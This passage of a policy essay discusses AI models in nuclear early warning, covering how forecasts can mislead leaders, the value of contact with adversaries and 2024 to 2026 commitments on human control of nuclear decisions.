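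The two positions are compatible if the map given to leaders leaves out frequencies and describes peaceful endings in as much detail as violent ones. The map could also list what officers would expect to see on each path. Headquarters would then ask them to look for signs that a crisis is subsiding as well as signs of attack, which would weaken the collection loop. No trial has shown that leaders would avoid treating such a map as a prediction, and Tversky and Kahneman's result is a reason to expect that many would treat it as one.

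### Asking the adversary

The safeguards described so far rework information that one side already has. Direct contact can add information that side's model lacks, and it can interrupt the action loop before a precaution is misread. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used the Moscow–Washington hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were taking off to help the ship. A Soviet analyst who saw only the aircraft would have had much more reason for alarm.

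An adversary's assurances are weak evidence if it would also give them when planning an attack. In October 1962, the Soviet foreign minister assured President Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive, while missiles were already on the island. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance of attack and the adversary then says its troops are only on exercise. If it would say this 90% of the time when not planning an attack and 80% of the time when planning one, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. If it also lets observers visit the troops, which it would do 60% of the time when not planning an attack and 10% of the time when planning one, the visit alone would lower the estimate from 20% to 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show why contact is most useful when it produces evidence that is hard to fake.

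A message must also reach the people who read the warning system. In January 1995, a Norwegian scientific rocket set off a Russian alert because Norway's advance notice to Moscow never reached the radar operators. A strategic model could fail in the same way if diplomats learned that a military movement was an exercise but nobody entered that into the data.

In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board urged the US government to interview current and former Soviet and East European officials about the 1983 war scare while they were willing to talk. It also wanted the government to review how it managed its exercises and intelligence collection. Learning what had frightened the Soviets could have improved both the exercises and any later model of Soviet fears.

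### Human control and what the human believes

Official commitments mostly cover the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". In the same section, Congress welcomes AI as a way to strengthen the security of early warning networks. The section places no comparable condition on the analysis that comes before the president's decision.

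In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) quotes the White House statement and notes that an official Chinese summary echoed it.

The understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi two years later is vaguer. The day after they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. But China's state news agency reported Xi saying that the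 two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that Biden and Xi could easily agree to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons because neither would ever have considered handing it over to AI. He expects leaders to trust their own judgement too much to follow a machine against it, and thinks AI is more likely to lead people to miscalculate. His argument is convincing about delegation, but it offers no reassurance about a model whose output supports what a leader already believes, since a confident leader has no reason to resist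 it.

A president could comply with all these commitments and still act on a mistaken belief. Suppose an aide presents a model's forecast as independent confirmation of the reports it was based on, and the president concludes that an attack is nearly certain. The president then decides alone to launch, and human officers carry out the order. Humans control the launch throughout, but the president orders it because the same evidence was counted twice.

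Some governments have used broader wording. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, though Shanahan points out that their text does not mention AI. The original draft of a US-led declaration on military AI contained nearly the same words, but the published version omits them and does not mention nuclear weapons. Even a commitment that covers "informing" would do little without a rule about what human control of an assessment requires. Under a loose reading, an analyst would meet the commitment by approving a model's summary without opening the reports.

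New American legislation may add some useful record-keeping. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, which would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft does not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill proposed. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI. If the repository covered warning models, it would start a record of their false alarms. Congress had still not settled the final act in November 2026, when Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that a senator expected it to be resolved together with defence spending.
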